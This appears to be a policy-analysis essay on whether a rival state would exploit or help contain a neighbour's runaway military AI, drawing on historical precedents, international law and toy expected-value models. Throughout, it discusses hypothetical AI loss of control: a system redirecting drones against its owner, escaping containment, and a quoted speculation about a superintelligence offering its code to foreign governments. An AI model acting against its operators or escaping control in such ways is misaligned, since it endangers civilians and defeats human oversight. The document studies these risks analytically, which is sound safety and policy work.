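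A system that fires on everyone still defends the islands, so Brant may overestimate its temporary advantage D. The figure of 0.35 fits a case where most of Calder's aircraft and drones are out of action. If stray drones and missile batteries cut D by half, to 0.175, it is only 0.025 above the threshold for the one-year window. Fires at Calder's bases would convince Brant that the collapse is real, but they would also show that the system still has weapons.

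Winning might not end the fighting either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that defence planning deals with states and human groups and overlooks powerful AI systems that direct themselves. Calder's government could surrender the islands and still be unable to stop the drones. Brant would already have taken losses in the war, and would then have to keep fighting a system it had no way to negotiate with.

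Brant's own AI could add to the confusion. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that failures become harder to predict when many different AI systems and people interact in a war. They call this part of their argument speculative, and are writing about wars in which at least one side is not a great power. Still, Brant's engineers have probably not tested their drones against a Calder system that even Calder no longer understands.

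### Removing the people who could regain control

Air campaigns often start with strikes on headquarters, communications and power stations. Calder's engineers might be working in those buildings, and they would need the power and the telephones.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists measures a country could use to contain a runaway system. These include legal authority to order emergency shutdowns across whole sectors, the ability to split networks into isolated segments, and control over who gets computing power in an emergency. All of these measures need officials who can give orders and people who can carry them out. The paper also considers cases where containment delays a disaster but doesn't stop the system from trying to take over. Containment of that kind needs constant attention, so the system may break out if the people maintaining it are dead or have fled.

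Calder's engineers would also depend on civilians. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise said the government would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks. During an invasion, a telephone company in Calder may have nobody free to provide that information. The government might also have reassigned the engineers by then to get the air force flying, whatever the consequences.

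Kempkey and colleagues say that war could make it harder to see that a system is getting out of control, to work out which system or person is responsible, and to intervene. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin and that AI-assisted monitoring and public information, such as satellite images, might make problems easier to see. Difficulty intervening seems the most serious of the three problems in Calder, because everyone already knows that something is wrong and the engineers need access to the machines.

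Killing the engineers endangers Brant only if the system keeps running without them and can reach beyond Calder. If it runs in one isolated data centre, losing the engineers would prolong Calder's trouble but leave Brant's territory safe, although any troops on the islands would still be within range. Bombing might also destroy the computers the system depends on, and Brant could then claim to be containing it. The size of the attack also affects how much it interferes with the repairs. Landing on an outlying island might not harm the engineers, but bombing the capital probably would.

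### Capturing a copy

Brant might copy the weights from a captured server or steal them over a network. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect rivals to try this if the United States builds a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. But they argue that a system able to defeat every other military would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A weaker version of this argument applies to Calder's system, because the capabilities that would make it more useful to Brant's armed forces would also let it do more damage inside Brant.

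The copy is dangerous only if it contains the fault. If the system redirected Calder's drones because of something it learned in training, the fault is in the weights, and Brant's copy has it too. If a corrupted database in Calder caused the trouble, Brant's copy might work properly. Brant's engineers may not be able to tell which was the cause, since Calder's engineers couldn't, even with the original system. If the copy needs Calder's custom chips to run, it would be neither useful nor dangerous to Brant unless Brant captured the chips as well.

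There are also good reasons to want a copy. Some players in the Robot Insurgency exercise thought it would be valuable to capture and study versions of the AI, partly to develop countermeasures. A careful laboratory could study them on isolated computers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends managing the danger by controlling where people deploy a system, its affordances and its permissions, and a laboratory can restrict all three.

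An air force can't restrict them nearly as much, because a system with no connection to sensors or weapons has little military value. Kempkey and colleagues think war may push governments to deploy AI before it is safe, depending on how much speed or capability they would lose by being careful. They add that commanders' preference for predictable systems could outweigh this pressure. It might in Brant, since few officers would want to use software that had just burned its owner's fuel depots. The risk seems greater a year later, after Brant's engineers have announced that they found the fault.

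Brant's copy would also make the original problem harder to contain. As long as only Calder has its system, everyone knows which engineers to help and which machines to watch. *The Closing Window* says that even if only a small group has a model's weights, it would be extremely difficult to check that nobody has copied them further. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario, run with three groups, that raises a similar problem. Criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so officials could at least put pressure on its developer. They lost that leverage when the second part introduced an equally capable rival model whose weights were open to anyone.

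### The Scots and the plague

An army that gathers to exploit a rival's disaster can suffer the same disaster. In 1349, while plague was killing a large part of England's population, a Scottish army assembled in Selkirk Forest to invade. According to the English chronicler Henry Knighton, the Scots believed that God was punishing the English. Then plague broke out in the Scottish camp. Knighton reports that about 5,000 Scots soon died, and that the English caught up with many of the survivors as they went home.

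Knighton was a canon in Leicester who wrote decades later, and the story flatters his own side. The figure of 5,000 may be little more than a guess. But plague did reach Scotland at about that time, and it would have spread easily in a crowded camp.

The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Plague could infect any human being, whereas an AI system can run only on suitable machines. Traders and travellers would almost certainly have brought the disease to Scotland anyway, so the planned invasion can at most have hastened its arrival. Finally, nobody in England was close to a cure that an invasion might have interrupted, but interrupting a fix is perhaps the greatest danger in Calder's case.

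The Scots' mistake about the cause does apply here. They thought only their enemy had the weakness, but they had it too. Brant's ministers would make the same mistake if they blamed Calder's failure on Calder's incompetence while using much the same AI in their own forces.

### Using the runaway system as an ally

Brant might also see the system as an opportunity. Brant could time its landing to coincide with the system's attacks on Calder's bases. It could also sabotage Calder's repairs, which would lengthen the window and give Brant's ships a better chance of arriving in time. In either case, Brant would be relying on a system it doesn't control.

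Germany made a similar bet in 1917. It was fighting Russia, which had just overthrown its tsar, and it let Lenin and about thirty other exiles cross Germany by train on their way home from Switzerland, hoping they would disrupt the Russian war effort. In November Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power, and in March 1918 they signed a peace treaty that gave up huge territories. Germany moved dozens of divisions west for its last great offensive.

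German commanders then began to worry about their own soldiers, who had been in contact with revolutionary troops. General Max Hoffmann, who had helped negotiate the treaty, later claimed that Bolshevism had corrupted the eastern army so badly that the high command didn't dare move some of its divisions west. In early November 1918 Germany expelled the Soviet ambassador for spreading revolutionary propaganda. Within days there was a revolution in Germany, and the Kaiser abdicated.

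The Bolsheviks whom Germany had helped in Russia probably played only a small part in Germany's own collapse, although German fear of them was real. By November 1918 the German army was losing in the west and civilians were going hungry. The German revolution began with sailors who refused to sail out for a hopeless last battle. Generals who had lost the war also had an obvious motive to blame the Bolsheviks. Germany did get the peace it wanted in the east.

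Lenin was also much easier to predict than a runaway AI. He had said publicly that he wanted Russia out of the war, and his aims overlapped with Germany's for a while. Brant has no comparable evidence about what Calder's system will do next. Germany was also desperate, in the third year of a war on two fronts, whereas Brant is at peace and could wait.

Research on foreign support for rebels addresses the problem of control more directly. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), by Idean Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham, treats such support as delegation. A state that arms another country's rebels saves its own soldiers but gives up some control over how the war is fought and for what purpose. The study found that rebels of moderate strength were the most likely to get support. Very weak groups can't do much with it, and very strong ones don't need it or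 the conditions attached to it. *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), by Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood, found that rebels with foreign sponsors tended to commit more violence against civilians, because they depended less on the local population.

Even a sponsor with troops in the country can lose control of the leader it backs. In 1997, Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila overthrow the ruler of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The next year Kabila ordered their forces to leave, and both countries were soon fighting his government.

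Sponsors do have some influence over rebels, because they can withhold money, weapons or a safe place to retreat to, and because rebels understand threats and can make deals. Brant would take on the risks of sponsoring rebels without any of this influence, since the system runs on Calder's electricity and doesn't respond to messages.

A much more capable system might offer to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. This is speculation about systems far beyond Calder's, but if something like it happened, a government in Brant's position would be an obvious recipient. That government would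 have no good way to check the promise, and running the code would give the system a second place to run.

Officials might find a powerful model attractive even without an offer. In a post about RAND's exercises, Girven lists Robot Insurgency alongside another called Cyber Surprise, whose players wanted to acquire a rival's model or disrupt it. Those aims conflict if the model is a runaway, since a government hoping to acquire it has a reason to keep it running, and one trying to disrupt it may get in the way of the engineers. The exercise is better evidence that officials would be tempted than that they would act, since a model that has turned on its owner should appeal to them less.

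### Comparing attack with help

Spillover can make attacking less worthwhile and helping more worthwhile. Let s be the extra chance of spillover if Brant attacks, and let H be Brant's loss if spillover happens, as a multiple of the islands' whole value. Spillover then reduces Brant's expected gain from attacking by sH.

In the one-year window, if we leave out nuclear retaliation, Brant gains 0.20 by attacking rather than holding back and taking Calder's best temporary concession. If attacking raises the chance of spillover by 0.10 and the loss from spillover would equal the value of the islands, the gain falls to 0.10. Suppose helping Calder would reduce the chance of spillover by 0.08, but Brant would lose 0.05 from giving the aid and from Calder's faster recovery. Helping would then be better than holding back by 0.03, but attacking would still be better than helping.

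If the loss is twice the islands' value, attacking gains nothing and helping gains 0.11:

| Loss from spillover, as a multiple of the islands' whole value | Gain from attacking | Gain from helping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.01 | Attack |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Attack |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Help |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | Help |
| 5 | −0.30 | 0.35 | Help |

Helping becomes better than attacking when the loss exceeds about 1.4 times the islands' value. Between 1.4 and 2 times that value, attacking is still better for Brant than holding back, so a government that considered only those two options would attack, even though it could do better by helping.

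These probabilities are illustrative. Suppose Calder's engineers have an 80% chance of containing the system if Brant leaves them alone, and an uncontained system has a 50% chance of harming Brant. The chance of spillover is then 10%. If an attack cuts their chance of containing it to 60%, spillover rises to 20%, which is the increase of 0.10 used above. To reduce spillover by 0.08, help would have to raise the chance of containment to 96%, which seems optimistic. If help raises it only to 90%, the reduction is 0.05. Helping then breaks even when the loss equals the islands' value and gains 0.05 when the loss is twice that.

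As with nuclear retaliation, only the added risk counts against an attack. If the system is already spreading through shared software, as NotPetya did, and Brant's attack wouldn't affect this, Brant has a reason to help Calder stop it but no extra reason not to attack. The losses from weapons that fire on Brant's fleet should be counted mainly in D and in the cost of the war. Brant can avoid the danger from a captured copy by not taking one, or at least by never connecting it to anything. So most of the 0.10 would have to come from interrupting Calder's repairs and from connections that the fighting opens up. If Brant can land without disturbing the engineers, s could be much smaller.

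If the system can't get out of Calder, Brant can ignore spillover. Attacking then gains 0.20, and helping loses 0.05. But Brant may not know whether the system can get out. If Brant thinks there is a one-half chance that the system could reach it, and the loss in that case would be twice the islands' value, the expected gains are 0.10 from attacking and 0.03 from helping. These are the same as if the system could certainly reach Brant but the loss were half as large. Calder therefore has some reason to let Brant believe that the system could spread, even if it can't.

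Nuclear retaliation changes the comparison more than spillover does. Even a 3% chance of losing ten times the islands' value makes attacking worse than holding back, by 0.10 times the islands' value. That leaves Brant to choose between holding back and helping. With the original figures, helping is better if the loss from spillover exceeds about 0.6 times the islands' value.

The calculation assumes that Calder makes its temporary concession whether or not Brant helps. If Brant has to give up the concession to help, its gain from helping falls by 0.05, from 0.11 to 0.06 when the loss is twice the islands' value. Calder might also pay for help, since it would get its air force back sooner. But it may not want Brant's engineers in its networks on any terms, and help that doesn't require access, such as a list of infected addresses or satellite images of stray drones, might do less to stop the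 system.

Brant can also protect itself by disconnecting from Calder's networks and checking its own software. Suppose this cuts the chance that an uncontained system harms Brant from 50% to 25%. Attacking then adds only 0.05 to the chance of spillover, and helping removes only 0.04. If the loss from spillover is twice the islands' value, the gain from attacking rises from 0 to 0.10 and the gain from helping falls from 0.11 to 0.03, so protecting itself gives Brant a reason to attack. Calder's officers might realize this too, and take a sudden loss of connections to Brant as a sign that the fleet is about to sail.

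## Could an attack be justified as containing the runaway system?

Suppose Calder's system starts firing on ships outside Calder's waters, and Brant bombs the data centre that runs it. Brant's government says it acted to protect everyone from the system. That may be true, but the data centre also plans flights for Calder's remaining aircraft, so the bombing leaves Calder even less able to defend its islands.

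Attacks on most useful targets have this double effect. If Brant shoots down the stray drones, Calder won't have them when its engineers regain control. If Brant jams the links that carry the system's orders, it also cuts off Calder's officers who are trying to send their own orders, and they might take the jamming for an attack on their nuclear command. Brant's ministers could even vote for the same strike for different reasons, one because they want the islands and another because they fear the drones.

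### Israel's attack on the weapons Assad left behind

No state is publicly known to have bombed another to stop a runaway AI. The closest precedent is probably Israel's campaign in Syria in December 2024, when it destroyed a neighbour's weapons after the government that owned them collapsed.

President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December as rebels took Damascus. Their leading faction, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, had roots in al-Qaeda. The United Nations (2025) reported that on 7 December armed people had climbed the fence of a UN position near the Golan Heights, shot at peacekeepers and looted an observation post. This happened near the ceasefire line, in a strip of Syrian land that Israel and Syria had agreed in 1974 to leave to UN observers. Israeli troops entered the strip on 8 December. They also took the Syrian side of Mount Hermon, which overlooks Damascus, and some points beyond the strip.

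The Israeli military said it carried out about 480 strikes in Syria in two days (Krever, *Israel strikes Syria 480 times and seizes territory*). About 350 of these hit airfields, air defences, missiles, drones, fighter jets, tanks and weapons factories, and the rest supported ground operations. Israeli ships attacked two naval ports where 15 Syrian vessels were docked. ACLED (2024), which collects data on armed conflicts, reports that the campaign destroyed 70–80% of the old regime's strategic military capabilities within 48 hours.

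Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the bombing so that the weapons "would not fall into the hands of the jihadists", as Mackenzie and Al-Khalidi (2024) report in *Israeli Strikes Decimate Syrian Weapons Stockpiles, Navy*. His foreign minister specifically mentioned chemical weapons and long-range missiles. That concern explains the strikes on chemical weapons better than those on the navy, because a militia could hide nerve agent in a lorry and sell it but couldn't do much with warships. Netanyahu's broader reason does cover the ships, but it would also justify any state in disarming a neighbour whose next government it distrusts.

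Egypt and the Arab League accused Israel of exploiting Syria's instability, while the United States defended Israel's right to protect itself. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "extensive violations" of Syria's sovereignty (UN Geneva (2024)). The UN observer force, UNDOF, told Israel that the Israeli presence in the strip broke the 1974 agreement.

Israel's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the country's measures were "limited and temporary" (*Identical letters dated 9 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2024). Netanyahu's office soon added that troops would stay until a force committed to the 1974 agreement was in place and Israel's border was secure, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 16 January 2025 Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, said that Syria honoured the agreement and would accept the peacekeepers. On 28 January Israel's defence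 minister, Israel Katz, said the troops would stay "indefinitely". By 18 February the troops had built ten positions in the strip, and on 23 February Netanyahu demanded that three southern Syrian provinces be demilitarised.

Israel had reason to doubt that al-Sharaa could enforce his promise, since he did not yet control the whole country. Still, Israel replaced its condition for leaving with a more demanding one instead of finding out whether he could meet the first.

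Almost two years later Israeli troops are still there. In October 2026 the US envoy to Syria called for an end to Israel's operations and said al-Sharaa was ready to agree to a non-aggression pact (Shafaq News' *US envoy Barrack urges Israel to halt Syria operations*). In November a UN envoy told the Security Council that Israeli military activities "continued relentlessly" (Arab News' *Syrian envoy tells UN Security Council the world has 'had enough'*). Katz said that month Israel would not pull back until "all jihadist threats from Syria are eliminated" (JNS's *Katz*), a condition that sets no obvious point at which Israel would have to leave.

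Arab 48's *تحليل* (2026) summarises an analysis by Elizabeth Tsurkov, a researcher on Syria, who draws on American sources involved in the talks. She reports that Israel and Syria have agreed on most terms of a security deal, but Netanyahu insists on keeping land that makes up less than 1% of Syria. In her view, Israel now holds this land for its own sake when it could have used it as a bargaining chip. Her interviews with residents suggest that the occupation has made people hostile who weren't at first.

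### What happened to the chemical weapons

The fear of chemical weapons was well founded, but bombing was a poor way to deal with them. On 12 December 2024 the international chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW (2024), warned that air strikes could spread contamination, destroy evidence of past attacks and cause dangerous chemicals to go missing. It did not yet know whether Israel had hit any chemical sites.

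Inspectors have since worked with the new government's consent. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, so the strikes had not removed the danger. More than 100 further sites may be linked to the programme (Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026)). Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 documents (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

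Brant would have a similar problem with Calder's AI. Brant's pilots could destroy the data centres they know about, but perhaps only Calder's engineers would know where the backups are. Working by consent was slow in Syria, though, where the inspectors verified the first destruction of munitions, 42 unfilled bombs, in August 2026, twenty months after Assad fell. If Calder's system were firing missiles, Brant couldn't wait nearly that long.

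The precedent is also imperfect because Calder still has a government. It was hard to say whom Israel could have asked for permission on 8 December 2024, but Brant could ask the Calder ministers it had been dealing with in a fishing dispute the week before.

### When the law allows force

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence against an armed attack. A state can also consent to another's use of force on its territory, which would give Brant the safest legal position. Calder's ministers might well let Brant shoot down drones they can't recall, and they could limit this permission to certain areas and days. But Brant would have to be sure that whoever gave permission had the authority to give it on Calder's behalf. Consent obtained by threatening to invade wouldn't count.

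If the system has already bombed one of Brant's ports, Brant can argue that Calder has attacked it. A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. It is much less clear whether this makes a malfunction an armed attack. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, India said it had fired the missile by accident because of a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but didn't fire back. A system that keeps firing is a harder case, because people in Brant need protection whether or not anyone in Calder meant to attack them.

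If the system hasn't hit Brant yet, the dispute is about how early a state may defend itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (2025), the international lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias applies the distinction between preemption and prevention to self-defence. A 2004 UN report accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. It said states should take less immediate dangers to the Security Council.

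Under some newer interpretations, whether an attack is "imminent" also depends on how likely it is, how severe it would be, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it. On this basis, Tsagourias argues that Israel's strikes in Syria could be lawful, given the harm that chemical or similar weapons could do and the record of attacks on Israel. He also warns that states that act on such risks can fall into "permanent anticipation".

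Other lawyers disagree. GIPA, a group that campaigns against wars of aggression, said in a statement that Israel's actions had no legal basis because there had been no relevant armed attack. Ben Saul, an independent UN expert on counter-terrorism and human rights, said a general right for states to disarm countries they dislike would be "a recipe for global chaos" (The New Arab, *Israeli strikes on Syria 'completely lawless', UN experts say*, 2024).

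The newer interpretations would help Brant, because an AI system might do great harm within minutes of the first warning. But Brant would still have to show that force was necessary, and force that makes the danger worse can't be necessary. In the previous section's example, an attack raised the chance of spillover from 10% to 20%. Brant would need a strike that stopped the system without hindering the people repairing it.

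Lawyers also recognise a plea of necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no state protested. That bombing looks a lot like containing a machine its owner can't stop. But the International Law Commission, the UN body that set out the plea in 2001, doesn't allow it to excuse breaches of the most fundamental rules, and lawyers widely count the ban on aggression among these. The plea might therefore cover sinking one of Calder's crewless boats drifting on the high seas, but probably not bombing a data centre inside Calder.

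### Is a runaway machine like an armed group?

Some states claim a right to attack an armed group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group from attacking them. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without Assad's consent. Mexico, Brazil and other governments have questioned the doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it.

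In *"Unwilling or Unable"* (2012), the American lawyer Ashley Deeks tried to make the test more precise. She proposed that the attacked state should prefer consent or cooperation to acting alone, and should ask the other state to address the threat and give it adequate time. The attacked state should also reasonably assess the other's capacity, its plan for addressing the threat and the two states' past dealings.

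Calder is clearly "unable". The doctrine exists to protect people under attack when the government across the border can't stop the attackers, and Brant's citizens need that protection whether the attacker is a militia or a machine. A strike on a machine may also kill nobody. If the law gave Brant no way to defend itself, Brant would probably ignore the law altogether, including the duty to ask first.

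The main objection is that Calder's system is part of the state's own defences, unlike an armed group. When the United States bombed Islamic State, it weakened one of Assad's enemies and left his army largely alone. If Brant bombed Calder's system, it would be bombing equipment that Calder's forces use to fight. Brant, as Calder's chief rival, would also be judging whether Calder was unable to stop the system, and almost any state is unable to do that in the first hours after a serious failure. If that were enough to justify an attack, governments would have a strong reason to hide their failures, and their neighbours would get less warning.

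Extending the doctrine seems reasonable for weapons that are firing on Brant and the equipment that directs them, but much less reasonable for the rest of Calder's forces. Deeks' conditions would also need some adjustment. If Brant asks for consent over Calder's ordinary networks, the system might intercept the request and act before the strike, so Brant's ambassador may have to deliver it in person. Adequate time may mean an hour if missiles are landing, or several weeks if the system is confined to one base.

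### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a separate argument for attacking a rival's AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that might give it lasting dominance, and they think fear of sabotage will discourage states from seeking such dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

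"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A state would start by spying on a rival's developers, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The paper considers physical attacks probably unnecessary. To keep the arrangement stable and avoid attacks on data centres that only run chatbots, it recommends that states explain the ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

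RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and no intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. In his view, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the related criticism that a state might miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a project that posed no threat.

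Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a response to critics. The original proposal already addresses some of these points, since cyberattacks don't require bombing hundreds of targets and inspections would reduce the guesswork. But inspections can't determine how much progress is too much, so two governments could see the same data centre and still disagree about whether it justified sabotage.

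Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with a rival that is becoming too strong. They also give loss of control as a reason for sabotage, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every state's survival. Calder's system plans flights and directs drones, so it is far from a superintelligence. The larger difference is that Calder has become weaker. If a rival's new AI threatened to cut Brant's chance of winning a war from 50% to 20%, successful sabotage would bring it back to 50%. Calder's failure has already raised Brant's chance to 85%, so destroying more of Calder's equipment would push the two states further from balance.

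Deterrence also works differently after an accident. A threat of sabotage can persuade a government not to start a dangerous project, but Calder's ministers didn't choose to lose control, and threatening them won't restore it. If they had known that Brant would attack after any loss of control, they might have tested the system more carefully, but they would also have had more reason to keep the failure secret.

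Mazarr's point about credibility matters less here because, with Calder's air defences in disorder, Brant might be able to destroy the few critical data centres. That makes the threat more believable but also an attack more tempting.

In their proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable an AI project together. These would suit Calder better than sabotage. If Calder and Brant had agreed on one for their military systems, Brant could help stop Calder's without bombing anything. Calder would accept this only if the switch couldn't also disable its forces just before a war, and nobody has shown how to build one that both sides would trust.

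### How to tell containment from exploitation

Outsiders have to judge the motives of Brant's ministers by what Brant does. For each of five tests, the table compares how a state would act if it were containing the system with how Israel acted in Syria.

| Test | If Brant only wants to contain the system | Israel in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Does it seek consent? | It asks Calder's government first and offers help that Calder can refuse | No request to Syria before the campaign is publicly known |
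| Does it hit only the system? | It strikes weapons that are firing and the machines that direct them | It struck suspected chemical sites but also the navy, air defences and tanks |
| Does it keep territory? | It lands no garrison, or only a team to disable equipment | Its troops took a buffer strip and Mount Hermon |
| Does it admit outside observers? | Neutral engineers can inspect the targets and the damage | It put up roadblocks that restricted UN patrols |
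| Does it withdraw? | It leaves by a fixed date or once observers confirm that the system is off | Its troops remain almost two years later |

Israel did badly on these tests, but that doesn't prove its leaders were lying about the danger in December 2024. A government may enter a country out of real fear and then find the high ground too useful to give up. The tests show how far an operation goes beyond containment, and Brant's operation might pass them at first and fail them later.

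The limit on targets would be the hardest to judge in Calder, because the system may run on most of the air force. Brant could ask Calder's engineers which machines must be disabled. If they say cutting power to one building would contain the system, but Brant bombs six airfields, containment is no longer a good explanation for the attack.

It is also not enough for Brant to take no land. In the one-year example, suppose a strike does such lasting damage to Calder's air force that Brant's normal share of the islands' yield rises from 50% to 60% once the window closes. Brant would gain about 0.09 of the islands' whole value without landing any soldiers. It could offset some of this gain by paying to replace what it destroyed, but it would have little reason to do so if it wanted to weaken Calder.

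Some of the tests also can't be applied in time, because nobody can know on the first day whether Brant will withdraw. UN observers in Syria saw Israeli troops building positions from 8 December, but Israel was calling its presence temporary, and Katz did not say the troops would stay "indefinitely" until seven weeks later. Calder, at least, knows at once whether Brant asked for consent. Satellites can also show what Brant has sent. Jamming aircraft and a repair ship fit a plan to stop the system and go home, whereas landing craft loaded with concrete and air-defence batteries suggest that Brant means to stay.

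## How do third powers change the decision?

Brant's calculation has so far left out Dunmore, which has a defence treaty with Calder. Dunmore could send forces to help Calder, or warn Brant that it would. Brant may also have an ally that wants it to avoid conflict. Other states may want the islands too, and could join Brant's attack or take the islands before Brant does.

### The rescue of Ethiopia

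In July 1977, three years after Ethiopia's revolution, Somalia invaded the country to take the Ogaden, a mostly desert region with a Somali population. Ethiopia's new rulers had purged many of the army's best officers and were fighting rebels in several provinces, and the United States had stopped supplying them with arms. *The Ethiopia-Somalia War of 1977 Revisited* (Tareke, 2000) reports that Somalia had fewer soldiers than Ethiopia (35,000 against 47,000) but nearly three times as many tanks, and better ones. The Soviet Union had trained Somalia's army and supplied most of its equipment.

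By then the Soviet Union was arming Ethiopia too. In Tareke's view, Somalia most likely attacked when it did because it feared Soviet aid would erode its advantage. If so, the prospect of a third power rescuing Ethiopia hastened the attack. Somalia had enough ammunition and spare parts for about six months of fighting.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 1977 | About 5,000 Somali soldiers cross the border without insignia, posing as guerrillas, and fail |
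| 13 July | Somalia invades (most accounts say 23 July, but Tareke follows Ethiopian records) |
| 12 September | Somali forces capture Jijiga, a town on the way to eastern Ethiopia's main cities |
| Late September to early October | Soviet aircraft and tanks reach Ethiopia, as do two armoured battalions from South Yemen |
| 13 November | Somalia expels 1,800 Soviet military personnel and breaks off relations with Cuba |
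| December to mid-January 1978 | The Soviet Union sends Ethiopia arms worth about $1 billion |
| December to February | Cuban troops in Ethiopia grow from a few hundred to 3,000 in January and 18,000 in February |
| 22 January | Somalia's last big attack on the city of Harar fails |
| 5 March | Ethiopian and Cuban forces retake Jijiga |
| 23 March | Ethiopia declares the war over, although Somalia still holds nearly a third of what it seized |

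Some of the roughly 1,500 Soviet experts who helped Ethiopia had advised the Somali general staff only weeks before, so they knew its weaknesses. A Soviet general led the committee that planned the counter-offensive. After expelling the Soviet mission, Somalia had hoped for Western help but got little.

Tareke calls the intervention decisive in the last two months of the war. But he thinks Somalia probably wouldn't have won even without it, because the Ethiopians had already stopped the invasion. He relies heavily on Ethiopian military records, so he may give the defenders too much credit. Still, most of the Cubans arrived at least six months after the invasion, so they could help only because Ethiopia had held out that long.

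Calder's islands might fall within days. Dunmore might then arrive too late to defend them, but it could still drive Brant out later. Iraq occupied Kuwait in about two days in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out less than seven months later.

### What the risk of intervention costs the attacker

Let i be the chance that Dunmore intervenes, and m the amount by which this would reduce Brant's chance of winning. Attack then pays when

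**D > d + (1 − δ)(1 − p) + im.**

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dunmore intervenes, which would cut Brant's chance of winning from 85% to 55%. This reduces Brant's expected gain from attacking by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the islands' value. In the one-year window, attacking gained 0.20 without Dunmore, so it now gains only 0.05. If an attack also carries the expected spillover loss of 0.10 from the earlier example, Brant loses 0.05 by attacking.

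A state that joins Brant has the opposite effect, but it can't add 0.3, because Brant's chance of winning is already 0.85 and can rise by at most 0.15. A 50% chance of such an ally is therefore worth at most 0.075.

| Brant's gain from attacking | One-year window | Five-week window |
|---|---|---|
| No third power | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| 50% chance that Dunmore helps Calder | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| The same, with a spillover cost of 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
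| 50% chance that another state joins Brant, no spillover | 0.275 | 0.32 |

The five-week column is calculated as if Dunmore were as likely to arrive in time as it would be with a whole year. If the chance is only 25%, Brant gains 0.07 by attacking, even after accounting for spillover. Dunmore can make its timely arrival more credible by keeping ships or troops near the islands before anything goes wrong.

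The reduction of 0.3 may also be too small. Tareke writes that Somalia had no chance of success once the Soviet Union and Cuba had intervened. If Dunmore's intervention would cut Brant's chance of success from 85% to 15%, a 29% chance of intervention would be enough to cancel the one-year gain. These figures leave out the extra losses from fighting a larger enemy and the risk of nuclear retaliation, which alone could deter Brant.

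### The Soviet question of 1969

Dunmore would rather not fight, so it might try to convince Brant beforehand that it would intervene. If intervention would reduce Brant's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, Brant would give up the one-year attack only if it thought intervention was at least about 67% likely. If Brant already expects the spillover cost, 33% is enough. Brant's ministers therefore have good reason to find out what Dunmore would do, and the easiest way is to ask Dunmore.

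A Soviet diplomat asked the Americans a question like this in 1969. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought in March over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. China was still in the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign, begun in 1966, against supposed enemies within the Communist Party and society. China had only a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union began hinting that it might destroy the sites where they were made and kept.

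At a lunch in Washington on 18 August 1969, Boris Davydov of the Soviet embassy asked William Stearman, a State Department official, what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Stearman said he couldn't predict exactly, but the United States would view a major conflict with "considerable concern" and would want to stay out of it. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) recounts the conversation from the American record. This answer seems unlikely to have deterred an attack.

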